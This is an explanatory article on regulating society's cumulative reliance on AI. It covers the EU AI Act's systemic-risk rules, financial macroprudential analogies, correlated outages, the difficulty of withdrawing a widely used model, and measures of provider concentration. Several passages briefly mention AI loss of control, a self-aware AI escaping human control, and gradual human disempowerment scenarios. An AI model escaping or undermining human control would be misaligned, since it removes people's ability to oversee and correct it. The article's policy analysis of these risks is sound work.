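# Regulating society's cumulative reliance on AI

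## Model risk and cumulative reliance: two objects of regulation

Cumulative reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is the total dependence of a sector or a society on AI, summed over all users. Model risk is the chance that a particular AI model causes harm through error, misuse or misbehaviour. Most AI law so far deals with model risk, or with the risk of a particular use, such as screening job applicants. Regulating cumulative reliance would start with working out what would happen to hospitals, payment systems and power grids if the AI they use stopped working or became untrustworthy. Financial regulators already do something like this for other kinds of supplier, and much of the thinking on AI is based on their approach.

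Reliance on AI became a subject of its own when general-purpose models appeared. These are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, on which many different products run. Earlier AI software mostly did one job, such as reading number plates or flagging suspicious card payments, and when it failed, only that job stopped. Under the definition in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems. Activities that otherwise have nothing in common, such as payroll and ambulance dispatch, can therefore depend on a single supplier.

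### The supply chain beneath an AI product

One AI product can depend on several companies. For example, a hospital's emergency department uses software to sort arriving patients by urgency (triage). The hospital buys the software from a small health-technology company, which pays for access to a model developer's model instead of training its own. The software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The developer runs the model on computing power rented from a cloud provider, whose data centres use chips that one firm designed and another manufactured.

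In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide this chain into seven stages: chips, cloud, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms that distribute or enable those applications, and end users. A few companies dominate the chip and cloud stages. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to make them. Most developers train and run their models on Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Some companies also operate at several stages. Google, for example, sells cloud computing, gets data from YouTube, develops models and runs its own applications.

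How quickly a failure affects a hospital that uses AI triage software depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. If chip production halted, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and the hospital might notice only months later, when its suppliers could not add capacity. If the cloud provider went down, triage could stop within seconds. The hospital has no contract with the chipmaker or the cloud provider, and it may not know which cloud or even which model its triage software runs on. This is indirect dependence, which means reliance on a provider with whom the user has no contract, because a supplier's own supplier uses it. Anyone who added up a country's reliance by asking hospitals to list their suppliers would miss this dependence.

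### What goes into the total

Four things determine how large cumulative reliance is. The first is the number of critical functions that use AI. A critical function is an activity whose interruption would quickly harm many people, such as payments, emergency care or power supply. The second is concentration, the degree to which those functions depend on a few providers. The third is the extent to which failures are correlated, meaning that many users fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a component. Hospitals whose systems fail in the same hour cannot take each other's patients, as they could if the failures came on different days. The fourth is how hard it is to stop using an AI system. For a hospital, this depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully it could replace the provider, and on whether it has a fallback, a way to continue triage without the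 AI, at least in reduced form.

Heavy use of AI does not by itself make cumulative reliance large. Suppose every hospital in one country uses AI triage, but the systems come from a dozen unrelated suppliers and nurses still sort patients by hand one day a week. That country relies on AI less than one where half the hospitals use the same product and the nurses who knew the old method have retired. "Summed" is also a loose word, because the parts of cumulative reliance behave more like factors that are multiplied than amounts that are added. A really good fallback, for example, makes the other parts matter much less. There is also no agreed unit for the result.

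### A safe model that fails and a dangerous one that nobody needs

Suppose a model passes every safety test, is accurate, resists misuse and shows no sign of deceiving anyone. Most of a country's hospitals use it for triage, each having adopted it for good reasons of its own. A fault in a data centre then takes the model offline for nine hours. Ambulances queue, and stroke patients wait behind people with minor injuries. Nothing in the model's behaviour caused this, and no further testing of the model would have predicted it. The size of the harm depends on how many hospitals had adopted the model and whether any had kept their paper protocol.

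Now suppose that a different model can give a moderately skilled person real help in making a pathogen, and that it has a few hundred users, none of whom depends on it. Its model risk is severe, but it adds almost nothing to cumulative reliance. A regulator could order it off the market and disrupt very few people.

Product law, including the AI Act, gives regulators the power to recall or withdraw a product, and the Act's definition of a recall extends to disabling the system's use. This remedy works for the pathogen model, but disabling the triage model would cause the accident regulators want to prevent. One model can also pose both problems. If testers found a dangerous flaw in the triage model after most hospitals had adopted it, the regulator would have to choose between leaving a flawed model running and ordering an outage. Heavy reliance therefore also makes model risk harder to regulate,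 because using the strongest sanction would do serious harm.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closer than most AI laws to covering the triage outage. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do, as summarised in the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Triage software is regulated as a system. Annex III lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses, whose rules apply from 2 December 2027. Those rules bind each supplier and each deployer, and they are the same whether one hospital uses the product or all of them do.

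The law's other track addresses effects on society as a whole through systemic risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in a little under twelve days.

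According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the test or will meet it, and may argue against the classification. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce systemic risks. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

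Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, safety and fundamental rights.

Reach appears again in Annex XIII, which, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for models that the Commission designates by decision. Five describe the model: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, input and output types, and results on capability tests. The other two concern use. One is the number of registered end-users, and the other is a high impact on the internal market due to reach, which is presumed when at least 10,000 registered business users established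 in the EU have access to the model. So the Act does include a measure of how widely people use a model, and the question is whether that measure could apply to the hospitals.

Suppose the triage model fell below the compute threshold and would be classed as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. The Commission would immediately have trouble counting its users. The model developer's books may show the whole hospital sector as one business user, the health-technology company. The hospitals are that company's customers, and the patients are not registered as anyone's users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, find that counting those who call a model through an API generally underestimates its reach, at times substantially. They propose adding monthly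 reports from whoever runs the interface that people use.

That corrects the count, but the count still doesn't measure dependence. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, and they explicitly exclude its use in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. By their definition, a model that ten million people ask for recipes has more reach than one that runs three hundred grid control rooms. They also hold that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. This seems fair for the danger they had in mind, biased chatbots that gradually shift opinion, but it has little bearing on an outage in a critical service, which they did not study.

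The word "specific" is harder to interpret. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings. The strictest requires a whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models, which excludes many risks, such as discrimination and help with hacking, that older models also pose. The middle reading requires the level of risk to be markedly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons could then qualify, but a danger equally great in old and new models would not. The loosest reading requires only that the capability behind the risk be present in advanced models, so even ordinary errors in generated text could count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the middle reading is current law. The triage outage fits that reading poorly, because a data-centre fault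 takes down an old model as easily as a new one.

The opposite view has some support. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternatives, as Röttger and colleagues point out. A question-and-answer page from the European Commission also describes systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission could argue on this basis for designating a modest but heavily used model. The resulting duties would still fit such a model poorly. The Code of Practice, the 2025 guidance that developers can sign to show compliance, does not include service interruption among its four specified systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

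### What the compute threshold leaves out

Critics of the 10^25 threshold make two complaints. The more familiar one, which is not about reliance, is that training compute is a poor proxy for capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model whose strength came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that year. Counting the operations is also contentious, because a regulator has to decide whether to include, for instance, failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data.

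Hacker and colleagues also object that a compute threshold may overlook smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching large models that have little to do with how society runs. Better measurement would at least partly answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, and Article 51 already lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks. But Hacker and colleagues' objection would remain, because even a perfect measure of capability would not show who depends on the model.

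Which models count as "most advanced" changes as new ones are released. Hacker and colleagues warn that a model can therefore lose its systemic-risk status even though its risks and uses have not changed. This is backwards for regulating reliance, because organisations are often most dependent on software that they installed years ago and have built their routines around. Hacker and colleagues mention older AI in banking that keeps failing because of accumulated technical shortcuts. The fixed threshold reduces the problem for models above it, though a developer may contest the presumption of systemic risk.

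EU law does designate some companies by how many users they have. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU takes on systemic-risk duties, regardless of how advanced its technology is. Hacker and colleagues think this act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act would help the hospitals only a little, though, because its threshold is based on user numbers and a triage model has very few users.

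### Regulating by model, use, company or dependence

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large developers over rules that apply to models or uses. The rules might cover developers whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. They expect only five to ten firms to be at the frontier in the United States. They argue that much of the danger lies in what a company does, such as how it guards its technical secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders, and that rules based on a model's properties miss this. Their proposal concerns the most powerful systems and does not address narrow, single-purpose AI.

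Rules that attach to uses have a different weakness. In *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, Shur-Ofry objects that they treat each area of life in isolation, so that AI in an email service looks harmless and AI in a hospital looks risky, although errors can travel from one to the other. Shur-Ofry's example is the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which a power failure brought down internet connections and so disabled a control system that supervised the power grid. This made the power failure worse, and the disruption spread to railways, hospitals and banks. Shur-Ofry would make a system's connections to other systems part of its risk rating, and adds that reliance on a small number of models can raise the risk to everything connected to them. Shur-Ofry acknowledges that research on linked networks is young. The blackout is good evidence that such cascades happen between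 power and communications networks, but much weaker evidence of how often language models would cause them.

A rule that regulates dependence would start by identifying the functions that would stop if a provider failed. The clearest example is in financial law, where regulators directly oversee some suppliers, known as critical third parties, because their failure could disrupt a whole sector. The table applies each approach to the two imaginary models.

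| Rule attaches to | Typical trigger | Example | Safe triage model that goes offline | Dangerous model with few users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training compute or tested capability | AI Act, 10^25 presumption | Missed if the model is small | Caught if it crosses the threshold |
| Use | Purpose, such as hiring or triage | AI Act, high-risk uses | Covered one deployment at a time, with no view of the total | Missed unless someone puts it to a listed use |
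| Company | Annual spending on AI research or computing | Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Missed if the developer is small | Caught if the developer is large |
| Dependence | Functions that would stop if the provider failed | Oversight of critical third parties in finance | Caught | Missed |

A rule on dependence fails in exactly the cases where safety rules for models work, so it could supplement those rules but not replace them.

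### Microprudential and macroprudential supervision

Financial regulators make a similar distinction. Microprudential supervision deals with the soundness of each firm, such as whether a bank has enough capital to absorb its own losses and pay its depositors. Macroprudential supervision deals with the stability of the financial system as a whole. Both are needed because cautious steps by each firm can together harm all of them. A bank that has lost money can repair its position by selling bonds, and a supervisor looking only at that bank would approve the sale. But if every bank holds the same bonds and sells them in the same week, the price falls, the bonds they still hold lose value, and they all have to sell again.

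EU financial law defines systemic risk by its effects. The 2010 regulation that Hacker and colleagues quote describes it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. This definition has no equivalent of the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", so a chain of unremarkable banks can meet it. Hacker and colleagues also cite earlier scholars, including Keller and Kutterer, who find that the AI Act's concepts of risk are mostly below the macro level.

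Supervising each organisation separately misses the risk that many will fail at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a triage system that is down one day in a hundred. If the systems fail independently, the chance that ten or more are down on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run on the same model, and the outages come from that model, they all go down together three or four days a year. Each hospital's own record is the same in both cases, as is the average number of hospitals down per day, so an inspector who looked at each hospital separately would not see the difference. Real hospitals would fall somewhere in between, since they share some components and not others.

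The comparison with finance has limits. Banks owe one another money, so the collapse of one can ruin another. A hospital that loses its triage system sends patients to its neighbour, which is a milder kind of contagion. Financial supervisors can also measure capital, debt and exposures in euros, whereas Hacker and colleagues describe AI as far more opaque than markets that operate within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation. They also report the scholar Palumbo's constitutional concern that the EU's digital laws give regulators a vague idea of systemic risk and a good deal of discretion, while macroprudential powers rest on fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators. A macroprudential authority for AI would first need a legislature to decide which functions count as critical, and then figures on who supplies them and through which intermediaries.

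## Why separate decisions could add up to too much dependence

A legislature has a reason to act on cumulative reliance only if organisations that each decide sensibly for themselves would together depend on AI more than is good for society. The argument that they would has five premises:

1. Adopting AI is sensible for each organisation.
2. When many of them fail at the same time, part of the cost falls on outsiders.
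3. No user or provider sees or controls the total.
4. Reliance is hard to reverse.
5. A rule can reduce the expected loss by more than it costs in forgone benefits.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a problem. Premise 5 is about the remedy, and someone who accepts the rest can still reject it.

### Premise 1: adoption is sensible for each organisation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes why firms adopt AI even when they have doubts about it. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every step will lose business to rivals that use AI to make faster decisions about investments and supplies. A firm can also copy a working AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a new specialist needs years of training. And employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, which have few equivalents for AI.

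The early figures on adoption fit this account. In 2024, 13 per cent of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, according to Eurostat data reported in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). The share was above 25 per cent in Denmark and Sweden and below 4 per cent in Greece, Poland and Romania. These figures are two years old and count any use of AI, so they are better evidence of how fast firms adopt it than of how much they rely on it.

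The argument for regulating total reliance on AI doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. A hospital board could weigh every cost to the hospital correctly and still choose too much reliance, because some of the costs fall on other people. Much adoption may also be unwise for the users themselves. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. Better training might help users avoid such mistakes, but it wouldn't address the costs to other people.

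### Premise 2: outsiders bear part of the cost

When a decision harms people who had no part in it, economists call that harm an externality. The usual example is pollution from cars, which harms people who neither make nor drive them.

This example uses invented figures to show how AI triage could create an externality. Suppose that 100 hospitals use the same triage model, which fails for one day every two years. On that day, each hospital loses €100,000 in overtime and cancelled operations, and its patients lose another €400,000 because no neighbouring hospital can take them. Keeping a paper protocol and trained staff ready would prevent these losses and cost each hospital €120,000 a year. The hospital's own expected loss is only €50,000 a year, so its finance director turns the fallback down. With the patients' losses included, the expected loss is €250,000 a year, more than twice the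 cost of the fallback.

If the hospitals failed on different days, neighbours would take most of the patients, and the loss to outsiders might be only €20,000 per outage. The expected loss would then be €60,000 a year, and the finance director would be right to refuse the fallback. So most of the externality comes from hospitals failing at the same time. This also means that not every hospital needs the fallback. Once enough hospitals have one to treat the others' patients, buying more adds little safety.

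The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes how failures could spread across services and borders through shared models and shared clouds. This supports the idea that users can fail together, but it doesn't show whether the public's share of the loss is four times the hospital's, as in the example, or a tenth of it. Cecchetti and colleagues offer little help in estimating that share either. Their annex on AI's externalities covers unethical conduct by AI systems, job losses, international tensions, misuse of data and environmental damage, but they treat simultaneous failure separately, as a systemic risk. They say that systemic risks and market failures are closely related but do not match one to one.

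AI providers lose customers when their service fails, and the fear of this probably keeps outages rare. But a provider's loss of revenue and reputation may be much smaller than the harm to patients. Kolt, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 that companies building AI invest too little in preventing diffuse harm to society because they do not bear that harm themselves. Kolt is mostly concerned with unsafe behaviour by AI systems, and the argument is weaker for outages, because customers notice outages and will pay to avoid them.

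A hospital choosing between AI providers can compare how often each one fails, but it has little reason to pay extra for a provider that fails on different days from the one its neighbours use. The most dependable provider may therefore attract nearly every hospital, and the market would end up with fewer outages that each affect more hospitals.

### The comparison with electricity

Society depends on electricity far more than on AI, and hardly anyone thinks this was a mistake. *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt, 2024), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, begins with the history of electrification. When Edison demonstrated the light bulb in 1879, nobody had discovered the electron, and the bulb lasted between a few hours and a few days, while gas lamps lasted for months. By 1930, most American factories, offices and homes had electricity. If people could safely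 come to depend on something they understood so poorly, it is fair to ask why AI should be different.

People made dependence on electricity safe partly by preparing for power cuts. Hospitals keep generators, grid operators hold spare capacity in case a large power station fails, and authorities plan which customers to disconnect first in a shortage. The history of electricity therefore suggests that heavy dependence isn't always bad, but it gives little reason not to regulate it. Cecchetti and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aircraft, which developed very quickly after the Wright brothers' first flight and are now heavily regulated worldwide.

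AI also differs from electricity in ways that matter for fallbacks. A lamp works the same whichever power station supplies it, but a hospital that changes its AI model may get different answers about the same patient. Everyone notices a power cut, but a faulty model can keep giving plausible answers, so staff don't know to switch to the paper protocol. AI is easier to protect in one respect, because a provider can run copies of the same model in several countries. That would help if a data centre caught fire, but not if the model itself were flawed.

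### Premise 3: nobody sees or controls the total

Cecchetti and colleagues observe that financial institutions can be exposed to one another through "clients of clients of clients", and that probably nobody sees all of these links. Their example is the American insurer AIG, which had connections throughout the financial system. Even the firms that had contracts with AIG could not see most of its other exposures, and when it ran into trouble in 2008, they all hurried to close their positions.

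Managers may not know how much AI their staff use. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) describes how employees in critical infrastructure use AI tools informally ("shadow AI"), without the usual security and compliance checks and with very little visibility to the institution. An official survey of the AI systems that power companies have approved would miss this use.

The biggest cloud companies know their large customers, and the biggest model developers know who pays for their APIs. A regulator that combined a few of these customer lists could start to see who relies on which provider. But the lists may leave out indirect users such as hospitals, and no provider can tell from its own records whether a hospital could manage without the service. Providers also wouldn't act on the total if they knew it, because a developer that served 70 per cent of a country's hospitals would have no commercial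 reason to refuse the next one.

Mittelsteadt, who is wary of early AI rules, wants the United States to fund regular surveys of AI use and monitor which open-source software components are widely used. Mittelsteadt cites Log4Shell, a flaw in a common component that affected 94 per cent of cloud environments earlier this decade. The surveys would be voluntary, however, and companies can't report dependence they don't know about. Even a sceptic who thinks governments should only collect information therefore has a reason to consider compulsory reporting by suppliers.

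### Premise 4: reliance is hard to reverse

Leaving an AI provider can be expensive, and a user may have to do it at a bad time. Cecchetti and colleagues mention the costs that firms would face if their provider suffered a software fault, a ransomware attack or financial distress. Returning to human work may be harder still. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop spending money on learning a task once it looks likely to be automated, so the supply of people who can do it starts to shrink before AI has taken it over.

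A sudden loss of trust in an AI system can itself be a correlated failure. Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments showing that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. Reliance might therefore correct itself, but a nurse who no longer trusts an AI triage system still needs another way to sort patients. If a news report causes nurses across the country to abandon the system on the same morning, their hospitals are in much the same position as if it had gone offline.

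Competition law could make it easier to leave by giving users more alternatives. Authorities can block mergers and punish dominant companies that mistreat customers or rivals. Cecchetti and colleagues want competition policy to be part of the response, but they think it is difficult to apply because technology markets tend naturally towards a few large suppliers and AI companies operate across borders. Competition law also generally allows a company to become dominant by offering a better product, which may be how one triage model came to be used in most hospitals.

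A competitive market can be fragile if its companies all depend on the same model. A dozen triage companies might compete hard on price, giving competition authorities nothing to object to, but a fault in the model they share would affect every hospital they serve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests combining support for new AI companies with obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, so that no company becomes "too big to fail". That seems more promising than relying on competition alone, although it leaves open how a regulator would measure importance.

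### Premise 5: a rule can do more good than harm

The condition for a worthwhile rule is simple to write down. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a large simultaneous failure and *L* the loss if it happens. The rule changes these to *p′* and *L′*, and it costs *C* a year in administration and forgone benefits. The rule is worth having if

*pL* − *p′L′* > *C*.

Nobody has good figures for either side. In a policy note on their study, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues quote two 2024 estimates of how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu expects 0.05 to 0.06 per cent a year over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel expect 0.7 per cent a year. For an economy that produces €1 trillion a year, the lower estimate implies about €6 billion in extra annual output after ten years, and the higher one about €72 billion. A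 rule that gave up a tenth of that gain would cost about €600 million a year by the lower estimate and about €7 billion by the higher one. Both estimates predate much of what current AI systems can do.

Because *C* is so uncertain, the premise is much easier to defend for some rules than for others. Requiring a hospital to keep a fallback takes staff time but lets the hospital use as much AI as it likes. Limiting how many hospitals may use AI triage gives up some of its benefit, so supporters of a limit need to be confident that the benefit is small or the danger large.

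Mittelsteadt mainly objects that rules can come too early. Society finds out what is wrong with a technology by using it widely, so a rule that slows adoption also slows the discovery of dangers. AI can also reduce risks, for example by helping banks notice problems sooner, and delay would postpone those benefits. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that regulating too soon can hold back development, but warn that waiting too long may lead to a loss of control. They recommend phasing rules in.

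Learning from use works well for faults that show up one at a time. If a triage model misreads chest pain in elderly women, some hospital will notice, and the developer can correct it. A rare failure that affects every hospital at once comes without earlier cases to learn from, and by the time it happens the hospitals already depend on the model. Mittelsteadt's main example of a harmful rule is a requirement to certify models as free of risk before release, which laboratory testing could never satisfy. Unlike that requirement, a duty to keep a fallback would not delay any release.

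Rules can also fail in practice. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for advanced AI, lists regulatory capture, slower innovation and shadow AI among the ways its scheme could go wrong. Capture is a particular risk because rules on concentration would apply to the companies with the most money to spend on lobbying. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without official approval, could make a badly designed limit do more harm than good. If a hospital is barred from buying an AI system and its doctors use a public chatbot instead, the hospital still relies on AI, but the regulator can no longer see it.

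### The European Systemic Risk Board study

A December 2025 study by Cecchetti and colleagues is the most thorough examination of these questions for one sector, finance. They wrote it for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the stability of the whole financial system, though the views are their own. They list eleven existing features of AI and compare each with five sources of systemic risk that economists already recognise.

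| Source of systemic risk | What it means in finance | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatches and information sensitivity | Banks owe money that customers can withdraw at once but hold assets they cannot sell quickly, so bad news can start a run | Users discover a flaw in a trusted model and rush to undo decisions based on it |
| Common exposure | Many institutions face the same risk | Institutions use similar models and take similar positions |
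| Interconnectedness | Institutions have a complex web of claims on one another | A few AI providers become hubs of the system |
| Lack of substitutability | Very few suppliers offer a critical service | Users cannot quickly change provider when one fails |
| Leverage and procyclicality | Debt magnifies losses, so booms and busts feed on themselves | Institutions react to shocks faster and in the same way |

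Cecchetti and colleagues judge whether each feature of AI creates or amplifies each source of risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems adds to all five sources. The concentration of providers and the uniformity of models each add to four. Uncertainty about AI's legal status adds only to the lack of substitutes, since an adverse court ruling could stop a provider from operating. They also find that two possible future features, complete human reliance on AI and self-awareness that leads to a loss of human control, would each add to four sources.

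The grid is carefully reasoned, but it contains no measurements. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how strong any of the effects are, so a feature that adds to two sources could be more dangerous than one that adds to four. The grid is most useful as a list of things to investigate.

The paper attributes these risks to three market failures. One is imperfect competition, which results from the high fixed cost of building AI and from network effects. Another is unequal information, because providers know far more about their systems than users or authorities do. The third is bounded rationality. People have limited time, knowledge and ability to think problems through, which can lead them to accept an AI's answer because it looks better than their own. Each failure suggests its own remedy, such as competition policy for market power and disclosure for unequal information.

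They think financial authorities can probably manage without new powers if they recalibrate existing tools, for example by adjusting capital requirements and making wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They also raise the idea of giving AI providers some "skin in the game", a financial stake in the outcome. But they add that provider concentration, model uniformity and more frequent cyber-attacks may need "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

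The exception covers much of the subject, because concentration and uniformity are central to cumulative reliance. Cecchetti and colleagues also note that AI providers are outside the remit of the EU's macroprudential authorities, because they aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. They reached their verdict by extrapolating from developments up to autumn 2025, and they warn that AI could change finance so much that authorities would have to design a new approach.

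The verdict is even less reassuring outside finance, because recalibrating existing tools is sensible only where suitable tools exist. Like banks, hospitals have common exposures, hidden connections and few substitutes for their suppliers. But a health regulator has no capital requirement to adjust, and no equivalent of a central bank to provide extra nurses in an emergency.

### How dependence weakens the power to withdraw a model

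Dependence on AI would be a problem even if services almost never went down, because regulators will hesitate to withdraw an unsafe model that critical functions need. This is a stronger argument than the one so far, which depends on outages.

Wider use of an unsafe model increases the harm it causes as well as the cost of withdrawing it, so it doesn't necessarily make a regulator less likely to withdraw the model. Suppose testers find a flaw in the triage model that will take a month to fix. If ten hospitals use the model, leaving it in service causes an expected €5 million of harm, while withdrawing it costs €2 million because neighbouring hospitals can take patients. The regulator withdraws it. If 100 hospitals use it, the expected harm rises to €50 million, but withdrawal costs €80 million because no neighbouring hospitals are left to help. The regulator then leaves the model running.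 The argument works only if the cost of interruption grows faster than the harm from the flaw, and premise 2 gives a reason to expect that.

A developer that knows its model is too important to switch off has less to fear from breaking the rules, much like a bank that expects a government rescue. Cecchetti and colleagues write that, in finance, rules lose credibility when enforcement is unlikely to succeed. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes ways for developers to restrict or remove models after release, says that reputational, financial and legal risks may also deter developers from doing so voluntarily. It recommends that developers agree with customers in advance that such corrections may happen, and provide fallback systems when they do.

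Regulators have milder options, such as fining the developer, stopping it from taking new customers or ordering a return to an earlier version of the model. These work well against a flaw that does its damage slowly, but are less useful if criminals are already exploiting the flaw or if the earlier version has it too. The evidence for the enforcement argument is also thin. The argument rests mainly on the analogy with banks, and a determined regulator might be more willing to impose an outage than that analogy suggests.

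*The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines legal powers to interrupt AI agents, proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption, with sector rules setting the level required. Existing and proposed laws require less. The EU AI Act mentions backup plans only as something a robust system may include. A US bill that *The Law of Stop* discusses would have a cabinet secretary consider requiring a move to a backup system or an earlier version, subject to the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That condition is understandable, but it makes the power weakest where dependence is greatest. A working fallback removes this difficulty by making the model easy to withdraw, without limiting how many hospitals use it.

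### Gradual loss of human influence

The broadest arguments about dependence concern who directs society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy, pay taxes and obey orders. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

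Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. They expect the loss of influence in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against laws protecting workers. People might keep the right to vote while the state needed their cooperation less and less. They think the loss of influence could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction, without anyone planning it and with every AI system working as intended.

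*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different path to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes a long series of smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and job losses, which weaken society until a further shock brings it down. In the paper's example, set in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and a public that no longer trusts its institutions fails to cooperate in the recovery.

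One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason for better monitoring, and proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do with systemic risk.

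Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both arguments include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out resistance. People who feel threatened by a technology organise, strike and vote, which can slow or reverse a trend. The objection is a little unfair, as Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why attempts to resist might fail. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would have to be, so it is hard to say how likely either outcome is.

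People can depend on AI without losing their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It argues that people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes a similar distinction for individuals. It says that deferring to an AI isn't a problem in itself, but can become one if it distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really their own.

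If Kulveit and colleagues are right, rules designed for outages would not help much. A hospital could protect itself against one AI failing by buying a second from an unrelated company. That would satisfy a regulator worried about interruptions, but it would do nothing to preserve a role for people. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest limiting AI directly, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more valuable the use it forbids, and countries that refuse to adopt the rule may grow richer than those that do.

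## Concentration: how much rests on a few providers, and how to measure it

A regulator that wanted to protect hospitals from a shared outage would first have to find out how many of them depend on each provider. Economists have long measured concentration to judge mergers. Their methods need some changes to suit cumulative reliance, because a competition authority mostly wants to know whether a company could raise its prices, while this regulator needs to know what would stop working if the company failed.

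### Market share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The simplest measure is the market share of the largest provider, or of the largest three together. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every provider. It is the sum of the squares of their market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Each *s* is one provider's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large providers extra weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

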